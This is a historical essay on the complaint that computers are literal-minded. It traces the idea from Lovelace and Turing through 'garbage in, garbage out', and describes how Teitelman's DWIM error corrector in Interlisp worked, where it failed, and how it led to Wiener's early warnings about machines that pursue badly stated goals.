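# The literal-minded computer, Teitelman's DWIM, and the picture of AI as a genie

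## What programmers meant when they called computers literal

A literal-minded computer is one that carries out the exact command it receives, whatever the user wanted. Programmers have complained about this, joked about it and warned beginners of it since the first electronic machines. Around 1970 Warren Teitelman, a programmer at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to address the problem by building DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", a facility that guessed what a mistyped command should have been. Writers on artificial intelligence use a similar picture, the literal genie, a powerful wish-granter that satisfies the wording of a wish but misses its purpose. Whether the complaint, the facility and the genie are all part of one story depends a good deal on what the programmers were complaining about, which was not always the same thing.

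### Cards, terminals and Lisp

In the early 1960s a programmer could go days without touching the computer. *History of Interlisp* describes how Teitelman, as a graduate student at MIT in 1962, submitted his programs as a deck of punched cards, which the machine ran in a batch with other people's. He collected the output a few hours later if he was lucky, and otherwise the next day, so a single wrong character could set him back a day. Certain bugs produced a printout that was one long row of left parentheses.

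Time-sharing, which let many people at terminals use one computer at once, reached MIT in 1964. Its designers wanted to get more use out of a very expensive machine. According to Teitelman, the surprise was how much faster people got their programs working, because they no longer lost their train of thought between runs. He compares the change to settling a matter in conversation instead of by letter. Programmers now lost far less time to a slip, but they were sitting at the terminal when it happened.

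Teitelman worked in Lisp, a language that suited AI research. A Lisp program consists of lists inside parentheses. For example, (PLUS 2 3) is an instruction to add 2 and 3. Since a program is itself a list, another program can take it apart and change it. An interpreter reads such an expression and immediately works out its value, using a record of what each name stands for. Harold Abelson and Gerald Jay Sussman call this record the environment in their textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* (first published in 1985). When a name has no entry there, an ordinary interpreter stops and prints an error message.

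### Three ways to be misunderstood

Suppose someone at a Lisp terminal wants the sum of 2 and 3 and types (PLSU 2 3). No function has that name, so the interpreter stops. When a machine stops with an error because it cannot interpret an input, that input is a *rejected command*.

If the same person absent-mindedly types (TIMES 2 3), the interpreter prints 6. This is a *wrong command*, meaning valid input that the machine carries out though the user meant something else.

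The last case, *unwanted means*, needs a different sort of program, one that takes a goal and picks its own steps. The program reaches the stated goal in a way the user would have forbidden. For example, a clerk tells it to reduce the number of unpaid bills in a file to zero, and it deletes the bills.

"It does what I tell it" exactly fits only the case of the wrong command, where the user said to multiply and the machine multiplied. Given (PLSU 2 3), the machine does nothing, and the user's complaint is that any person looking on would have understood. The saying still holds if "I" means whoever wrote the interpreter and told it to stop at unknown names, but that isn't the user. In the case of the bills, the clerk described how things should stand at the end but didn't say how to get there. The result fits the clerk's words, which is why it feels like literalness, but the damage came from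 a deletion that nobody had asked for.

Rejected and wrong commands are less distinct than these examples suggest, because the same typing mistake can produce either. If a programmer means to type (PLUS A B) but hits the neighbouring key and types (PLUS A V), the result is an error when V has no value and a wrong sum when it has one.

The grievance Teitelman remembered best was a rejected command. In 1960, when he was starting out in the programming language Fortran, he got the message "on line 70, DIMENSION is misspelled". Fortran programmers use the word DIMENSION to set aside room for a table of numbers. He wanted to know why the compiler, the program that translates Fortran for the machine, did not accept the word and carry on if it could identify it. He felt like a child whose parent had sent him to his room. People usually have this sort of experience in mind when they complain that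 computers are literal-minded, but they are using the term loosely, because the computer had plainly not done what he told it to do.

### Lovelace, Hartree and the word "only"

The oldest text that people cite for the saying is an article about the Analytical Engine, a machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The article began as Luigi Menabrea's report, in French, on lectures that Babbage gave in Turin in 1840. Ada Lovelace translated it in 1843 and added long Notes. In Note G, which the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she wrote that the engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

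That sentence does not contain the word "only". She states the limit in the sentences around it, denying that the engine can originate anything or anticipate any truth. She opens the Note by warning readers against exaggerating the engine's powers, and then against undervaluing it once the first excitement has worn off. Her subject is originality, and she does not discuss users whose orders go wrong.

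Lovelace also considered the user who gives the wrong command. Earlier in the Notes, she allows that the cards may give wrong orders to a mechanism that itself makes no mistakes. That passage is a better precedent for the programmers' complaint than her famous line. For the most part, however, she treated the engine's exactness as its great attraction. She notes that of about 295 coefficients in the theory of the moon's motion, only 101 agreed completely across several astronomers' calculations. She thought the disagreements came from errors in calculation, bad observations, or both. She expected the engine to eliminate the calculation errors, but promised nothing about the observations.

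The word "only" came a century after Lovelace, from people arguing about whether machines think. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), by Bernardo Gonçalves, quotes a letter that the physicist Douglas Hartree sent to the *Times* in November 1946 to object to the term "electronic brain". Hartree wrote that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do", and that their instructions come from human operators. In a book three years later, he cited Lovelace in support. *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, also by Gonçalves, covers the dispute between Hartree and Alan Turing more fully and describes how Hartree used her Notes to play down the idea that computers could match distinctively human abilities. But Hartree left open whether engineers might one day build equipment that would think for itself.

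Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, quotes that concession and agrees with it. His quotation of Lovelace's sentence contains no "only", but four pages later he restates her objection loosely, perhaps from memory, as the claim that "the machine can only do what we tell it to do". This paraphrase of a view he was arguing against is almost the same as the programmers' saying.

Turing's best-known reply to Lovelace was that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* calls this a peculiar way to take a remark about originating things. It probably is a peculiar answer to Lovelace, but it describes programming very well. The machine had done what Turing set it up to do, and he had not worked out what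 that was. An onlooker can also find it impossible to predict a machine that follows its instructions perfectly. Turing mentions a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

### Whose garbage?

"Garbage in, garbage out" is better documented and had a different purpose. The earliest printed use cited in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) is from an Indiana newspaper, the *Hammond Times*, of 10 November 1957. In that article, Army programmer William Mellin explained that a sloppily programmed problem gets an equally incorrect answer, and that the machine cannot correct the mistakes because "It can't think for itself." The newspaper article presents the phrase as part of programmers' daily vocabulary, so they were presumably using it before it appeared in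 print.

Nobody knows who first said "garbage in, garbage out". Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* notes that the 1957 article is one year earlier than the date for Fuechsel and six years earlier than the date for Crowley, two men who often get the credit. *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, an entry in the free online computing dictionary FOLDOC, names a third man, Wilf Hey, but gives no date. Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, found a 1959 business journal that credits only "one consultant".

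Within a few years, what people called garbage changed, and the blame moved from the people who wrote programs to the people who used them. For Mellin, the garbage was the program, and the programmer was at fault. In July 1961 Vice-Admiral John Hayward, a deputy chief of naval operations, used the phrase to say that a system is only as good as "the men who operate it" (quoted in *GIGO (1961)*, a posting to a linguists' mailing list). That December W. E. Patton, a reader of the *Los Angeles Times*, complained that data-processing people had coined "Gigo" "to defend their position". He wrote that a proper system would include controls on its input.

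Patton and Teitelman both thought the computer was being stupid, but Patton wanted it to reject more commands, while Teitelman, looking at his misspelled DIMENSION, wanted it to reject fewer.

The Jargon File's entry for *GIGO* shows how programmers went on using the phrase. They said it to "lusers" (a rude spelling of "users") who complained that a program failed to "do the right thing" with imperfect input. The Jargon File is a dictionary of slang compiled by hackers, in the older sense of devoted programmers. According to the history in The Jargon File (2003), Raphael Finkel started it at Stanford in 1975, and Mark Crispin copied it to MIT the following year. A printed version came out as *The Hacker's Dictionary* in 1983, and Eric Raymond revived the File in 1990 after seven idle years. Its early contributors came from a few places, including BBN, so it comes from a community close to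 Teitelman's, and it has an entry for DWIM.

An entry in the Jargon File is decent evidence that people in those laboratories used a word by the date of that version, but poor evidence of who coined it. The file's editors warn that their notes on where words came from are "probably the least reliable information in the lexicon". Hackers in different places often invented the same word independently, and new words spread too fast over the networks for anyone to catch the first use. The editors also admit that a dictionary of slang changes the slang, since people pick up words from it. Agreement between dictionaries doesn't help much, since one may have copied the other. FOLDOC's entry on "garbage", for example, repeats the Jargon File's nearly word for word, and credits it.

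The early version of *The Jargon File*, which Steele, Finkel and colleagues compiled in the 1970s and early 1980s, defines "barf" as choking on input, perhaps with an error message, and "bug" as an unwanted and unintended property of a program. Hackers therefore had different words for a program rejecting a command and a fault in a program that may still run to the end, even if the general complaint about literal computers did not distinguish between them.

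The verse is more clearly folklore. In *Programming*, a message to a mailing list about old computers, Nico (2016) wrote out a rhyme from his early days in the trade, "ca 1969". It begins "I really hate this damned machine", the speaker wishes somebody would sell it, and it ends "it never does quite what I want / but only what I tell it". In *An old rhyme about computers*, ThosRTanner recalled meeting it in the early 1980s with slightly different words and guessed that it was older. Neither names an author or a printed copy, and the date of 1969 rests on one man's memory after nearly half a century. The wording varies about as one would expect of a rhyme that people passed around.

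Of these sayings, the verse best describes what happens when someone gives a computer the wrong command. The speaker curses the machine for three lines, then admits fault in the last. King (2016), in *Programming*, quotes a reader of Nico's message who replied that he was still working on a "do-what-I-want" program and had so far designed the screen, which was a single big red button.

### Incantations and spells

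Programmers who wrote books for other programmers compared their work to magic. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) uses the comparison to describe both the joys and the woes of programming. One of the joys is typing "the correct incantation" and seeing a display screen come to life. One of the woes is having to get it perfectly right. If a single character or pause of the incantation is out of place, "the magic doesn't work". Brooks thought that adjusting to this demand was the hardest part of learning to program. He also seems to have liked the comparison for its own sake. In an extract that the trade magazine *Datamation* ran in December 1974, he uses it instead to explain why programmers expect to finish on time, wondering whether "this modern sorcery" attracts people who believe in fairy godmothers.

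In *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, Abelson and Sussman also compare programs to a sorcerer's spells. They liken the novice to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. A correctly working computer, they write, executes programs "precisely and accurately", so beginners have to learn to anticipate "the consequences of their conjuring". Brooks's magician mispronounces a word and nothing happens, as when a computer rejects a command, but the apprentice's spell works, as when a computer carries out a command that was wrong.

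Exact obedience also had its attractions. Joseph Weizenbaum (1975), a computer scientist at MIT, wrote that no playwright, stage director or emperor had ever held such absolute authority as a programmer has over a program. He thought this power corrupts the programmer.

None of these writers had in mind a machine that reaches a goal by unwanted means. The magic in their books does not work out how to grant a wish. The apprentice comes closest, since he wanted water and got a flood, but he had ordered the broom to carry water and did not know the word to stop it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had already used folk tales to warn about machines that pursue a goal. Abelson and Sussman used the apprentice for a more modest purpose, to make their students check their work. According to the *Preface to the First Edition*, their book was the text for MIT's entry-level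 computer science subject, which was required for every student majoring in electrical engineering or computer science.

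## How DWIM guessed what a programmer meant

Abelson and Sussman wanted students to check their own work, but Teitelman thought the computer should do some of the checking, since he considered people's time more valuable than the machine's. The misspelled DIMENSION had frustrated him, but he got the idea for DWIM from a faulty terminal. One night the keys were sticking on the Model 33 teletype he was using, a typewriter-like terminal, so letters came out doubled and Lisp kept stopping at undefined names. It struck him that any competent Lisp programmer watching over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for.

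*Automatic Error Correction*, the DWIM chapter of the Interlisp manual, opens with the claim that another Lisp programmer could correct a surprisingly large share of users' errors without knowing what the program was for. DWIM had no description of the program's purpose either. It tried to work out only what the user had meant to type, which is less than the name "Do What I Mean" suggests.

### From PILOT to DWIM

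Teitelman had wanted a more helpful machine since his student days. *PILOT* (1966), his doctoral thesis at MIT under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, describes a system that made it easier to change programs. Its main technique was "advising", which let the user attach extra instructions to run before or after an existing function without knowing how that function worked.

The name DWIM already appears in the thesis, but it refers to something else there. PILOT included a pattern-matching language called FLIP, in which a double dash could stand for any of several symbols depending on where it appeared. In a footnote, Teitelman calls the dash a "DWIM statement" and spells out the abbreviation. The FLIP user is vague on purpose, not by mistake, and leaves the program to fill in the exact symbol.

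The name goes back at least to 1966, but the error corrector came later, and exactly when is less clear. Teitelman's 2008 history dates it to 1970, while Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) gives 1968. The later date must be wrong, because *The BBN-LISP System Reference Manual* (Bobrow, Murphy and Teitelman, April 1969) devotes sixteen pages to DWIM and prints the output of a session with it. For the philosophy behind DWIM, the manual cites a conference paper due the following month, Teitelman's *Toward a Programming Laboratory* (1969), which describes a version of PILOT inside BBN-LISP that takes corrective action when it detects an error in a running program. All this fits 1968 well. Teitelman was writing his history some forty years afterwards and may have been thinking of the version for the new computer that BBN bought in 1969.

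In 1972 Teitelman and Daniel Bobrow left BBN for PARC, Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, and BBN-LISP became Interlisp. Most of what follows comes from the Interlisp manual, which has the fullest account of how DWIM worked.

### What happened after an error

When the BBN-LISP interpreter met a name with no value, or a list whose first word was not a function, it called a function named FAULTEVAL or, in some cases, another named FAULTAPPLY. Normally these two functions just produced an error. When the user switched DWIM on, the system redefined them to try fixing the mistake first.

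DWIM tried its possible fixes in a set order. The manual lists ten for a name with no value. One early step was to look for an 8 or a 9 in the name, because on many terminals those digits shared keys with the left and right parentheses, and a typist who missed the shift key got the digit. Later in the sequence, DWIM ran any rules the user had added. It tried spelling correction last, starting with the variables of the function where the error occurred and then using a more general list. If nothing worked, the program stopped with the usual error.

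A missing parenthesis did more damage than a misspelling, since it changed which words belonged together. In one of the manual's examples the user types:

```
(SETQ X (LIST (CONS 8CAR Y) (CDR Z)) Y)
```

As it stands, CONS receives only 8CAR and Y. DWIM assumed that the typist had not noticed the slip and had typed all the later parentheses as if the first one were there. It rebuilt the whole expression accordingly:

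```
(SETQ X (LIST (CONS (CAR Y) (CDR Z)) Y))
```

Now (CDR Z) belongs to CONS and the last Y belongs to LIST. Teitelman recalled that this kind of error was particularly nasty to fix by hand, because the user had to rearrange the structure as well as remove the digit.

Once DWIM had a corrected expression, it evaluated it and returned the value to the interpreter, which used it in place of the missing value. The program then continued from that point instead of starting again. DWIM also repaired the user's function wherever it could, so the same error would not recur. It could not do this if a program had built the faulty expression while running, so it had to make the same correction every time.

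Teitelman soon used the same machinery to handle expressions that the user had typed intentionally but the interpreter treated as errors. For example, (X + Y) is not proper Lisp because X is not a function, so the interpreter passed it to DWIM, which could translate it into (PLUS X Y). He added loops beginning with FOR and WHILE in the same way. In 1971 he went further with CLISP, or Conversational Lisp, a more English-like notation that he later counted among the system's less successful features.

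### A factorial with five mistakes

The manual's main example is a function called FACT, which computes factorials. The factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6, and the factorial of 0 is 1. A correct definition looks like this:

```
(FACT
  (LAMBDA (N)
    (COND
      ((ZEROP N) 1)
      (T (ITIMES N (FACT (SUB1 N)))))))
```

COND goes through its clauses in order and uses the first one whose test is true. If N is zero, the answer is 1. The symbol T always counts as true, so the second clause covers every other number, and multiplies N by the factorial of N minus 1. The user in the example types the two clauses as follows, with a square bracket at the end to close everything still open:

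```
((ZEROP N9 1) ((T (ITIMS N (FACCT 8SUB1 N]
```

He then asks for FACT(3). The interpreter starts on the first clause and finds that N9 has no value. DWIM proposes to read the 9 as a right parenthesis, and the user agrees. Since N is 3, the interpreter goes on to the second clause, where an extra parenthesis makes T look like the name of a function. DWIM applies a special rule for misplaced T clauses and removes the extra pair. It then changes ITIMS to ITIMES and FACCT to FACT as the interpreter reaches each one. Finally, DWIM proposes to change 8SUB1 to a left parenthesis followed by SUB1. The user approves, and the terminal prints 6.

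FACT has to run four times to get that answer, for 3, 2, 1 and 0, but all five errors occur on the first run. DWIM has repaired the definition by the time FACT calls itself, so the definition is correct when the user prints it afterwards.

Bobrow and colleagues show nearly the same session in 1969, so the facility could already do all this on BBN's older machine. The example stayed in the manual for years. In the *DWIM* chapter of a later edition, the user types N0 and 9SUB1, because the parentheses were one key further to the right on newer keyboards.

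Even when DWIM had found the right correction, it sometimes had to ask the user before continuing the program. Suppose the user puts the T clause inside the clause before it, after the expression that should have supplied the answer. By the time the interpreter reaches T and fails, it has already evaluated that expression and thrown away the value. DWIM can move the clause to its proper place, but it has to evaluate the expression again to get the value back. That may do harm if the expression changes something, for example by adding a record to a file. Unless everything in the expression was on a list of functions safe to repeat, DWIM asked the user whether it was "OK TO REEVALUATE".

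### Measuring a misspelling

To correct a spelling, DWIM compared the unknown word with the words on a list and gave each comparison a score out of 100:

closeness = 100 × (1 − disagreements ÷ length of the longer word)

CONX differs from CONS in one letter out of four, so it scores 75. The usual threshold was 70, so DWIM accepted one wrong letter in a word of four or more letters, but not in a three-letter word, where the score fell to 67. Longer words could contain more mistakes and still pass. For example, PRTTYPRNT lacks two letters of PRETTYPRINT and scores 82, while CS lacks two letters of CONS and scores 50.

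When counting disagreements, DWIM allowed for mistakes by both people and terminals. It ignored a swap of two letters if that was the only mistake, so NAD matched AND perfectly. It also ignored doubled letters, which a sticking key could produce, so even CONNSSS scored 100 against CONS. The manual attributes that kind of stutter to "certain teletype diseases." DWIM treated two characters on the same key, such as 1 and !, as the same character.

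Two swapped letters did count against a word that contained another mistake. IPULX, typed for IPLUS, has two swapped letters and a wrong last letter, so it scored 60 and DWIM rejected it. Fast typists were thought to swap letters more often, so they could change a setting to make DWIM ignore the swap, which raised the score to 80.

DWIM made no correction when two words tied for the best score. It left CONZ alone, for example, because CONZ is as close to COND as it is to CONS. For the same reason, CONX would also have gone uncorrected whenever both words were on the list, and the standard list of common functions contained both from the start. The 1969 version instead printed the tied candidates and let the user pick one by number.

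DWIM looked for the intended name mainly in four lists, because searching every name in the system would have been intolerably slow. One comparison took about a hundredth of a second, and going through a list of sixty words took half a second. The system added names to the lists as the user defined, edited or used them. Each list had a temporary section with room for 30 names, or 60 in one case, and when it was full the oldest name dropped out. A name that the user had once misspelled moved to a permanent section.

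DWIM's guesses depended on what the user had been doing. If he typed CALLS(EDITF) and later CALLLS(EDITV), DWIM could correct the second command because it had recorded CALLS from the first. It failed to correct the same slip if he had not yet used CALLS. A person who knew Lisp would have recognized the word in both cases.

### Silence as consent

Interlisp had two settings for how much DWIM should ask. In TRUSTING mode, DWIM made most corrections straight away and printed a note of each. In CAUTIOUS mode, the initial setting, it showed the user any proposed change to one of his functions and waited for an answer. In either mode, DWIM corrected a misspelled command without asking if the user had typed it for immediate execution. It always asked before replacing a digit with a parenthesis inside a function.

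If the user did not answer within a certain number of seconds, DWIM typed three dots and then YES for him. It waited three times as long when the question was about parentheses. A user who wanted more time could press the space bar, and DWIM would then wait indefinitely. The default was almost always yes, although Teitelman remembered it as depending on how close the match was. He also recalled that people would start a computation, go for coffee and come back to find it finished, with several corrections made. The manual's justification for these automatic corrections was that a wrong guess did no harm, since the user could undo it.

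The manual repeats the factorial example in CAUTIOUS mode. The user approves the first two corrections, lets the next two go through by not responding, and rejects the last. The program then stops at 8SUB1, as it would have without DWIM.

The 1969 version had three modes: BEGINNER, NOVICE and EXPERT. A beginner had to approve every change. For an expert, DWIM corrected a spelling at once if its confidence was at least 80 per cent. Between 50 and 80 per cent, it typed its guess and waited, initially for four seconds, to see whether the programmer objected. But even an expert had to approve some changes to parentheses. For example, if he wrote (CONS (X Y)) and X was not a function, he had probably typed an extra pair of parentheses. But he might instead have forgotten to define X as a function, which would be a mistake in the program's logic rather than in the typing.

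### Mistakes that raised no error

DWIM could act only when something called it, which normally happened after an error. Suppose the user had written IPLUS, which adds, where he wanted ITIMES, which multiplies. Every name in the definition would still have been valid, so FACT(3) would have returned 7 instead of 6 without an error, and DWIM would never have run. Someone who knew what a factorial is might have caught the mistake, but that requires knowing what the program is for, which Teitelman's onlooker did not need to know.

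The factorial session includes a misspelling that DWIM would not normally correct. Before he runs FACT, the user wants to see its definition, and he misspells both the command PRETTYPRINT and the name of the function. The misspelled command causes an error, which DWIM corrects. The misspelled name causes no error, because PRETTYPRINT, given a name without a definition, would normally just print (FACCT NOT PRINTABLE) and finish. The manual says this was "obviously not what the user meant."

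Teitelman solved this by changing PRETTYPRINT. In the 1969 system, turning on DWIM attached advice, the device from his thesis, to PRETTYPRINT and several other functions. The advice made them call the spelling corrector when they received an unrecognized name. In Interlisp the call was part of PRETTYPRINT itself. This worked well, but somebody had to anticipate each case, and each needed a sign of trouble that a program could detect. PRETTYPRINT could detect that FACCT had no definition, but nothing in the text of the faulty factorial would have shown that IPLUS was the wrong function.

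Over the years, more parts of the system came to use the spelling corrector, which corrected editor commands and file names. If a user called the editor without naming a function, the system chose the last one he had referred to. In a 1981 article on the Interlisp programming environment, Teitelman and Larry Masinter wrote that most users thought of DWIM as a single package, but that it embodied a general philosophy of interface design, according to which a system should make a reasonable interpretation of input it does not recognize. This philosophy covers more than spelling, but it does not cover commands that the system recognizes but the user did not intend.

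## What happened when DWIM guessed wrong

DWIM could not catch a valid command that the user had not intended, and its own corrections could produce one. If it replaced an unknown name with the wrong known name, Lisp would run the result without reporting an error. The people who built DWIM knew this and thought it hardly mattered.

### The manual's defence

*Automatic Error Correction* first defends DWIM by citing its record. After "experience with perhaps fifty different users", the developers had found that it seldom missed an error that a user thought it should have fixed, and almost never made a wrong correction.

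It then argues that even a wrong correction does no harm. DWIM acted only after an error, when the user would otherwise have had to step in himself. If the guess was wrong, he interrupted the computation, reversed DWIM's change with the UNDO command, and made the correction by hand. By this argument, a wrong guess added only a few keystrokes to the work he would have done without DWIM.

A footnote gives one possible exception. A wrong correction might start a destructive computation, which could lose information before the user interrupted it. The footnote continues, "We have not yet had such an incident occur."

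The record is weak evidence because the developers were judging their own system and gave an impression rather than a count of corrections and mistakes. By 1983 the manual's *DWIM* chapter had replaced the fifty users with "a large number of users" but kept the exception in a footnote. A later edition moves the exception into the main text and still reports no incident. There may have been none, or nobody may have gone back to check the sentence.

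The argument is better than the record, but it works only if the user notices the wrong guess. DWIM usually printed a note of what it had changed, but not always. In a message dated 24 October 1978, preserved in a source file for the manual from Xerox PARC, Teitelman wrote that DWIM would now ask before changing the case of letters in a user's program. Until then it had made these corrections "without any approval or notification".

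The user also had to be at the terminal to catch a wrong guess, and some users had gone for coffee. If nobody noticed the mistake, it stayed in the rewritten function, and the next run would raise no error. DWIM also moved each word it proposed to the front of its spelling list, even if the user rejected it.

### The missing backup files

The best-known account of a destructive guess is a story in the Jargon File, which the dictionary FOLDOC reproduces in its entry *DWIM*. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the program that carried out the commands people typed. Another programmer there wanted to free disk space by deleting old backup files. The editor named each backup by adding a dollar sign to the original file's name, and an asterisk in a command stood for any name, so he typed `delete *$`.

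There were no backup files. The system reported `*$ not found, assuming you meant 'delete *'` and started to delete every file on the disk. The programmer lost about half a dozen files before he stopped it with a "Vulcan nerve pinch", hackers' slang for a key combination that forces a restart. He later said he had been tempted to tie Teitelman to the chair in front of Teitelman's workstation and type `delete *$` twice. The first command would have deleted any backups, and DWIM would then have changed the second into a command to delete everything else.

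A literal-minded command interpreter would have reported that no file matched and deleted nothing. That would have suited this user, who wanted no backups on the disk and had none. The manual's defence assumes that he would have had to step in anyway, but he had made no mistake to correct. DWIM replaced his harmless command with a destructive one he had never typed, and he lost files even though he was at the terminal and reacted quickly.

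The early version of The Jargon File does not have this story. Its entry for DWIM only defines the word, as "able to guess, sometimes even correctly" what the user wanted, and as the name of the Interlisp function. The same version also uses "DWIM is incredibly hairy" to illustrate two senses of "hairy", overly complicated and incomprehensible. The story appears in a later text and may have been added with the extra commentary in *The Hacker's Dictionary*. According to the File's revision history, Raymond merged most of that book into the File in December 1990.

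This story is folklore, with no date or named victim. It does not directly contradict the manual, which describes Interlisp and not the PARC command interpreter. However, `*` and `*$` differ in one character out of two, so they score only 50 on Interlisp's spelling measure, well below the usual threshold of 70. Either the command interpreter used a looser rule or the story changed as people retold it. Even if nobody ever typed `delete *$`, the danger was real. The manual's footnote had already described this kind of accident, and Interlisp also corrected spelling without asking when the user had typed a command for immediate execution.

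### "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine"

According to the later Jargon File entry, some of DWIM's victims claimed that the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". Teitelman had written DWIM to fix his own typing errors, and it often mangled those of people who typed differently. *The Evolution of Lisp*, a history by Guy Steele and Richard Gabriel, makes the same criticism, but Steele also helped compile the Jargon File, so the two sources are not really independent.

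The charge is believable because Teitelman got the idea from a terminal that doubled his letters. But he also let users adapt DWIM to their own habits by specifying which keys carried the parentheses on their keyboards and by adding their own correction rules and synonyms.

The same entry records jokes about DWIM. People suggested it as a feature for any complicated program, or described it as the single instruction that the ideal computer would have. They also shouted it at computers that wouldn't do what they wanted, especially when they felt a technicality was getting in the way. The joke about the single instruction exaggerates the programmers' wish, since a computer with no other instruction would have to do what its users meant without being told. People who found this funny had accepted that a spelling corrector falls far short of it.

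"DWIMC", for "Do What I Mean, Correctly", dates from a time when computer scientists were enthusiastic about proving programs correct, which means showing mathematically that they satisfy a written specification. The extra word reflects the idea that doing what the programmer means may not be enough. For instance, he may be wrong about how to compute a factorial, and a machine that followed his idea would give the wrong answer.

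### Correcting commands in a mail program

H. L. Morgan also worked on the problem. In 1970 he described a spelling corrector that worked in both an operating system and a compiler. He wanted it to do about as well as an experienced programmer who glanced through a program without trying to understand its purpose, a standard very close to that of Teitelman's onlooker.

Few systems followed either man's example. Ivor Durham, David Lamb and James Saxe of Carnegie-Mellon University thought this strange, and in *Spelling Correction in User Interfaces* (1983) they measured how much a simple corrector could do. Their article attracted some interest outside computer science. Clark reproduced it in *A Possible Alternative to Min-Matching for System Define Keywords and Aliases* (1985), a memo on telescope control at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory.

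Durham and colleagues added their corrector to RdMail, an electronic mail program that several hundred researchers used heavily. When a command contained a word that was not in RdMail's vocabulary, the corrector looked for words in the vocabulary that differed from it by a single mistake: two neighbouring letters swapped, or one letter wrong, extra, or missing. If several words fitted, the user could choose among them. During the experiment, RdMail made each correction only after the user had confirmed it.

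In 41 days RdMail processed 455,811 command words and failed to identify 2,527 of them, or about one in 180. The new mechanism resolved 27 per cent of these failures, 16 per cent by correcting spelling and 11 per cent by asking users which command they meant by an ambiguous abbreviation. The corrector used about half a second of computing time a day.

Most of the remaining failures were not spelling mistakes. About a fifth of the total seemed to come from users who had forgotten a command or put its words together wrongly. Another 7 per cent came from a stray control character that users typed to pause the display, which RdMail could simply have ignored.

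The results are partial evidence against the charge that DWIM suited only Teitelman's typing. Among unrecognized words of three or more letters that looked like typing slips, 83 per cent fitted one of the four patterns. A 1964 study had found that the same four patterns accounted for over 80 per cent of spelling errors. People seem to make mostly a few common kinds of slip, and DWIM's scoring allowed for all four patterns in longer words.

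The results cast doubt on the manual's claim that wrong corrections almost never happened. When RdMail offered one or more spelling corrections, users accepted one only 66 per cent of the time. The rejections are only a rough measure of wrong guesses, because some people were playing with the corrector, including one who apparently misspelled the command Put 28 times in a row, and others may have turned down a good correction by accident. The researchers could not tell how many of the rejected corrections were right because they had not recorded whole commands, to protect privacy. Still, a program that had acted on every one of these guesses would have made many mistakes.

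### When to ask

A guess can be unsafe even when there is exactly one match. Durham and colleagues give an invented example in which a user types `overwite`. The corrector, which looks for only one mistake, finds a single matching command, Overwrite, which permanently removes messages the user has marked as deleted. The user had meant to type `dover wite`, to print a file called WITE on a printer called Dover, but had left out the first letter and the space.

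Asking the user first does not necessarily help. RdMail users were in the habit of pressing return to accept whatever answer the program suggested, so a user who saw "Do you mean 'Overwrite'?" with Yes as the suggested answer might press return and lose his messages. The researchers therefore made No the suggested answer. In Interlisp, by contrast, DWIM usually treated no response as a yes.

Asking also interrupts the user, even when the guess is right. Suppose that answering takes him two seconds and that one guess in a hundred is wrong. Correcting without asking then saves time on average if he can repair a wrong guess in less than 200 seconds. If one guess in three is wrong, roughly the share of offers that RdMail's users turned down, the limit falls to six seconds. If a wrong guess would destroy the only copy of a file, he could not repair it, so even a very accurate corrector should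 ask.

RdMail eventually worked much like this. It corrected misspellings of its main commands without asking, because users could either undo those commands or had to confirm them anyway. It asked before correcting the name of another program the user wanted to run, since the wrong program might delete files. Some users repeatedly asked for a way to turn off the command confirmations, and the maintainers added one. The researchers warned that these users were no longer protected if the corrector turned a typing error into "a valid, irreversible command", which is supposed to have happened to the PARC programmer.

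Sometimes a program should not guess at all. When a user typed only one letter, RdMail did not try to correct it, because too many commands would have matched. After a few months the researchers loosened their rule for two-letter words, and users complained that the corrector offered too many choices, most of them unexpected.

These designs support a fairly simple rule. A program may correct a command without asking if one reading is much more likely than the others, the user can easily reverse the result, and the program tells him what it did. If he could not reverse the result, the program should ask and treat silence as a no. It should not guess if the input is too short, fits several commands equally well, or already makes sense as typed. By this rule, the PARC command interpreter should have printed `*$ not found` and stopped.

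## How literal computers and DWIM entered talk of AI as a genie

Norbert Wiener compared machines to wish-granting magic in print in 1960, six years before the name DWIM appeared in Teitelman's thesis. He took the comparison from folk tales and used it to argue against people who found it reassuring that a computer does only what its makers tell it to do.

### Wiener and the monkey's paw

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it is doing. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. He also argued that even if people could eventually work out everything a machine was doing, it might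 finish its task before they had worked it out.

Wiener warned that a fast machine with a badly stated purpose could do its damage before anyone noticed. A machine trained on war games might win "a nominal victory on points" but leave the country destroyed. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than he could sell. Wiener then turned to tales in which, in his words, "the agencies of magic are literal-minded". In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation from his son's employer after factory machinery kills the son.

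The paw reaches the stated goal by unwanted means, but the genie in Wiener's article is murderous and neither grants wishes nor misreads anyone's words. He comes from the *Arabian Nights*, where a fisherman lets him out of a sealed vessel and finds that he has vowed to kill his rescuer.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener tells both stories at greater length, and the fisherman escapes by flattering the genie back into the jar. Another genie, the Slave of the Lamp, is the ideal subordinate, who wants no day off and never questions an order. Wiener still draws his rule about literalness from the monkey's paw. He writes that magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected automation to be "similarly literal-minded", especially in machines that learn. The book contains all the parts of the literal genie, but Wiener never combines them in one character.

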